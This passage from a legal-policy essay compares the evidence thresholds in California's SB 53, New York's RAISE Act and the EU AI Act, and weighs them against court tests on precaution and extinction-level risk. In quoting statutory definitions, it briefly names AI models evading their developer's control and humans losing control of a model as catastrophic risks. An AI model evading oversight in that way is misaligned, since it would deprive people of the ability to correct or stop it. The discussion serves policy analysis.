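They were also deciding what a government *must* do, whereas the cases about hormones, antibiotics and benzene were about what the authorities *may* do. A government might be allowed to act on a warning that is too weak to force it to act.

### The wording of AI laws

Legislators can require precautions before anyone has proved a danger in court, but they too must decide how much evidence should trigger each duty. The table gives the operative words of three current laws and shows whether the claim "AI could cause a catastrophe" would satisfy them on its own.

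| Provision | Operative words | What they trigger | Is the bare claim enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | "foreseeable and material risk" | Large developers must publish how they assess and manage the risk | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | "foreseeable and material risk" | Similar duties | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | "possible systemic risks" | The developer must assess and mitigate them | No, since the effects must be actual or "reasonably foreseeable" |
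| EU AI Act, Article 90 | "concrete identifiable risk" | Independent experts may alert the authorities | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | "serious and substantiated concern" | The European Commission may ask for mitigation | No |

SB 53, in force since January 2026, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commit a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade the control of its developer or user. The claim "AI could kill everyone" doesn't specify which of these would happen or why it is foreseeable. But the law gives no number for "foreseeable" or "material", so courts will decide how much evidence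 these words require.

However, the duties depend on a company's size and apply even if nobody has demonstrated a catastrophic risk. The law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its heavier duties fall on those with annual revenue above 500 million dollars. These larger companies must publish how they assess whether a model has capabilities that "could pose" a catastrophic risk. A possibility is therefore enough to make a company look for the danger, but the law does not forbid the release of any model. The law does prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A company that assured the public that its model could not possibly escape control might have to defend that claim.

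New York's legislature at first went further. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU AI Act also starts from size, presuming that a general-purpose model has the high-impact capabilities that can create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A developer that claims an exception for its model must give "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, so the company has to substantiate its reassurance, whereas in the German case the woman who gave the warning had to substantiate it. The Act then requires more evidence for more serious interventions. A developer must study risks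 that are merely "possible", but the Commission needs a "substantiated concern" before it may ask for mitigation. The strongest measure is withdrawing a model from the market, yet for this the Act requires only that it be "necessary and appropriate". If a developer challenged a withdrawal, the EU courts would presumably apply the test from *Pfizer* and ask whether the Commission had more than conjecture. The Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

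A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 sets out how developers can comply with the Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and humans losing control of a model. They must do this even if there is no prior evidence that the particular model is dangerous. They may proceed with a model only if they find the risks acceptable, and they have to leave a safety margin for the uncertainty in their own assessments, as Anthropic's policy did. The code also refers to the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess. The company decides which level of risk is acceptable, but it has to justify its choice.

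### When there is no second chance

These tests may suit only familiar hazards. Scientists could measure hormone residues, and factory workers had been breathing benzene for decades. If a court requires too much evidence about such a substance, people may die, but evidence accumulates and the authorities can correct the mistake, as OSHA did in 1987. Nobody could correct a mistake about human extinction, and the most convincing evidence of the danger might appear only when the catastrophe happens.

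The German judges replied that without a threshold, anyone could stop any research. The same objection applies to people who want less regulation. Bare possibilities can be cited for or against regulation, so a government could defend whatever it preferred to do by choosing which one to mention.

This is a good argument for having a threshold, but not for using the same one everywhere. Showing how a harm could happen takes different evidence from showing how often it does. Physicists could examine how an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere before anyone had exploded one, whereas estimates of benzene deaths depended on workers who had already fallen ill. If there is no second chance, it makes sense to require a credible mechanism but much less evidence of frequency, as the German principles do. The benzene test would be a poor model for extinction. Under that test, an agency that saw a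 40 per cent chance of a significant risk would have to wait, because that is not "more likely than not".

The German approach is harder to apply to AI, because the judges could use well-tested physics to separate reasonable doubts from speculation, and there is no comparable science for AI. One judge might dismiss almost every warning as speculation, while another might require the state to rule out catastrophes that nobody knows enough to rule out. But the Constitutional Court also held that authorities entering unexplored territory must gather the widest possible information and have experts analyse the risks. A court could enforce that duty without deciding whether advanced AI is dangerous.
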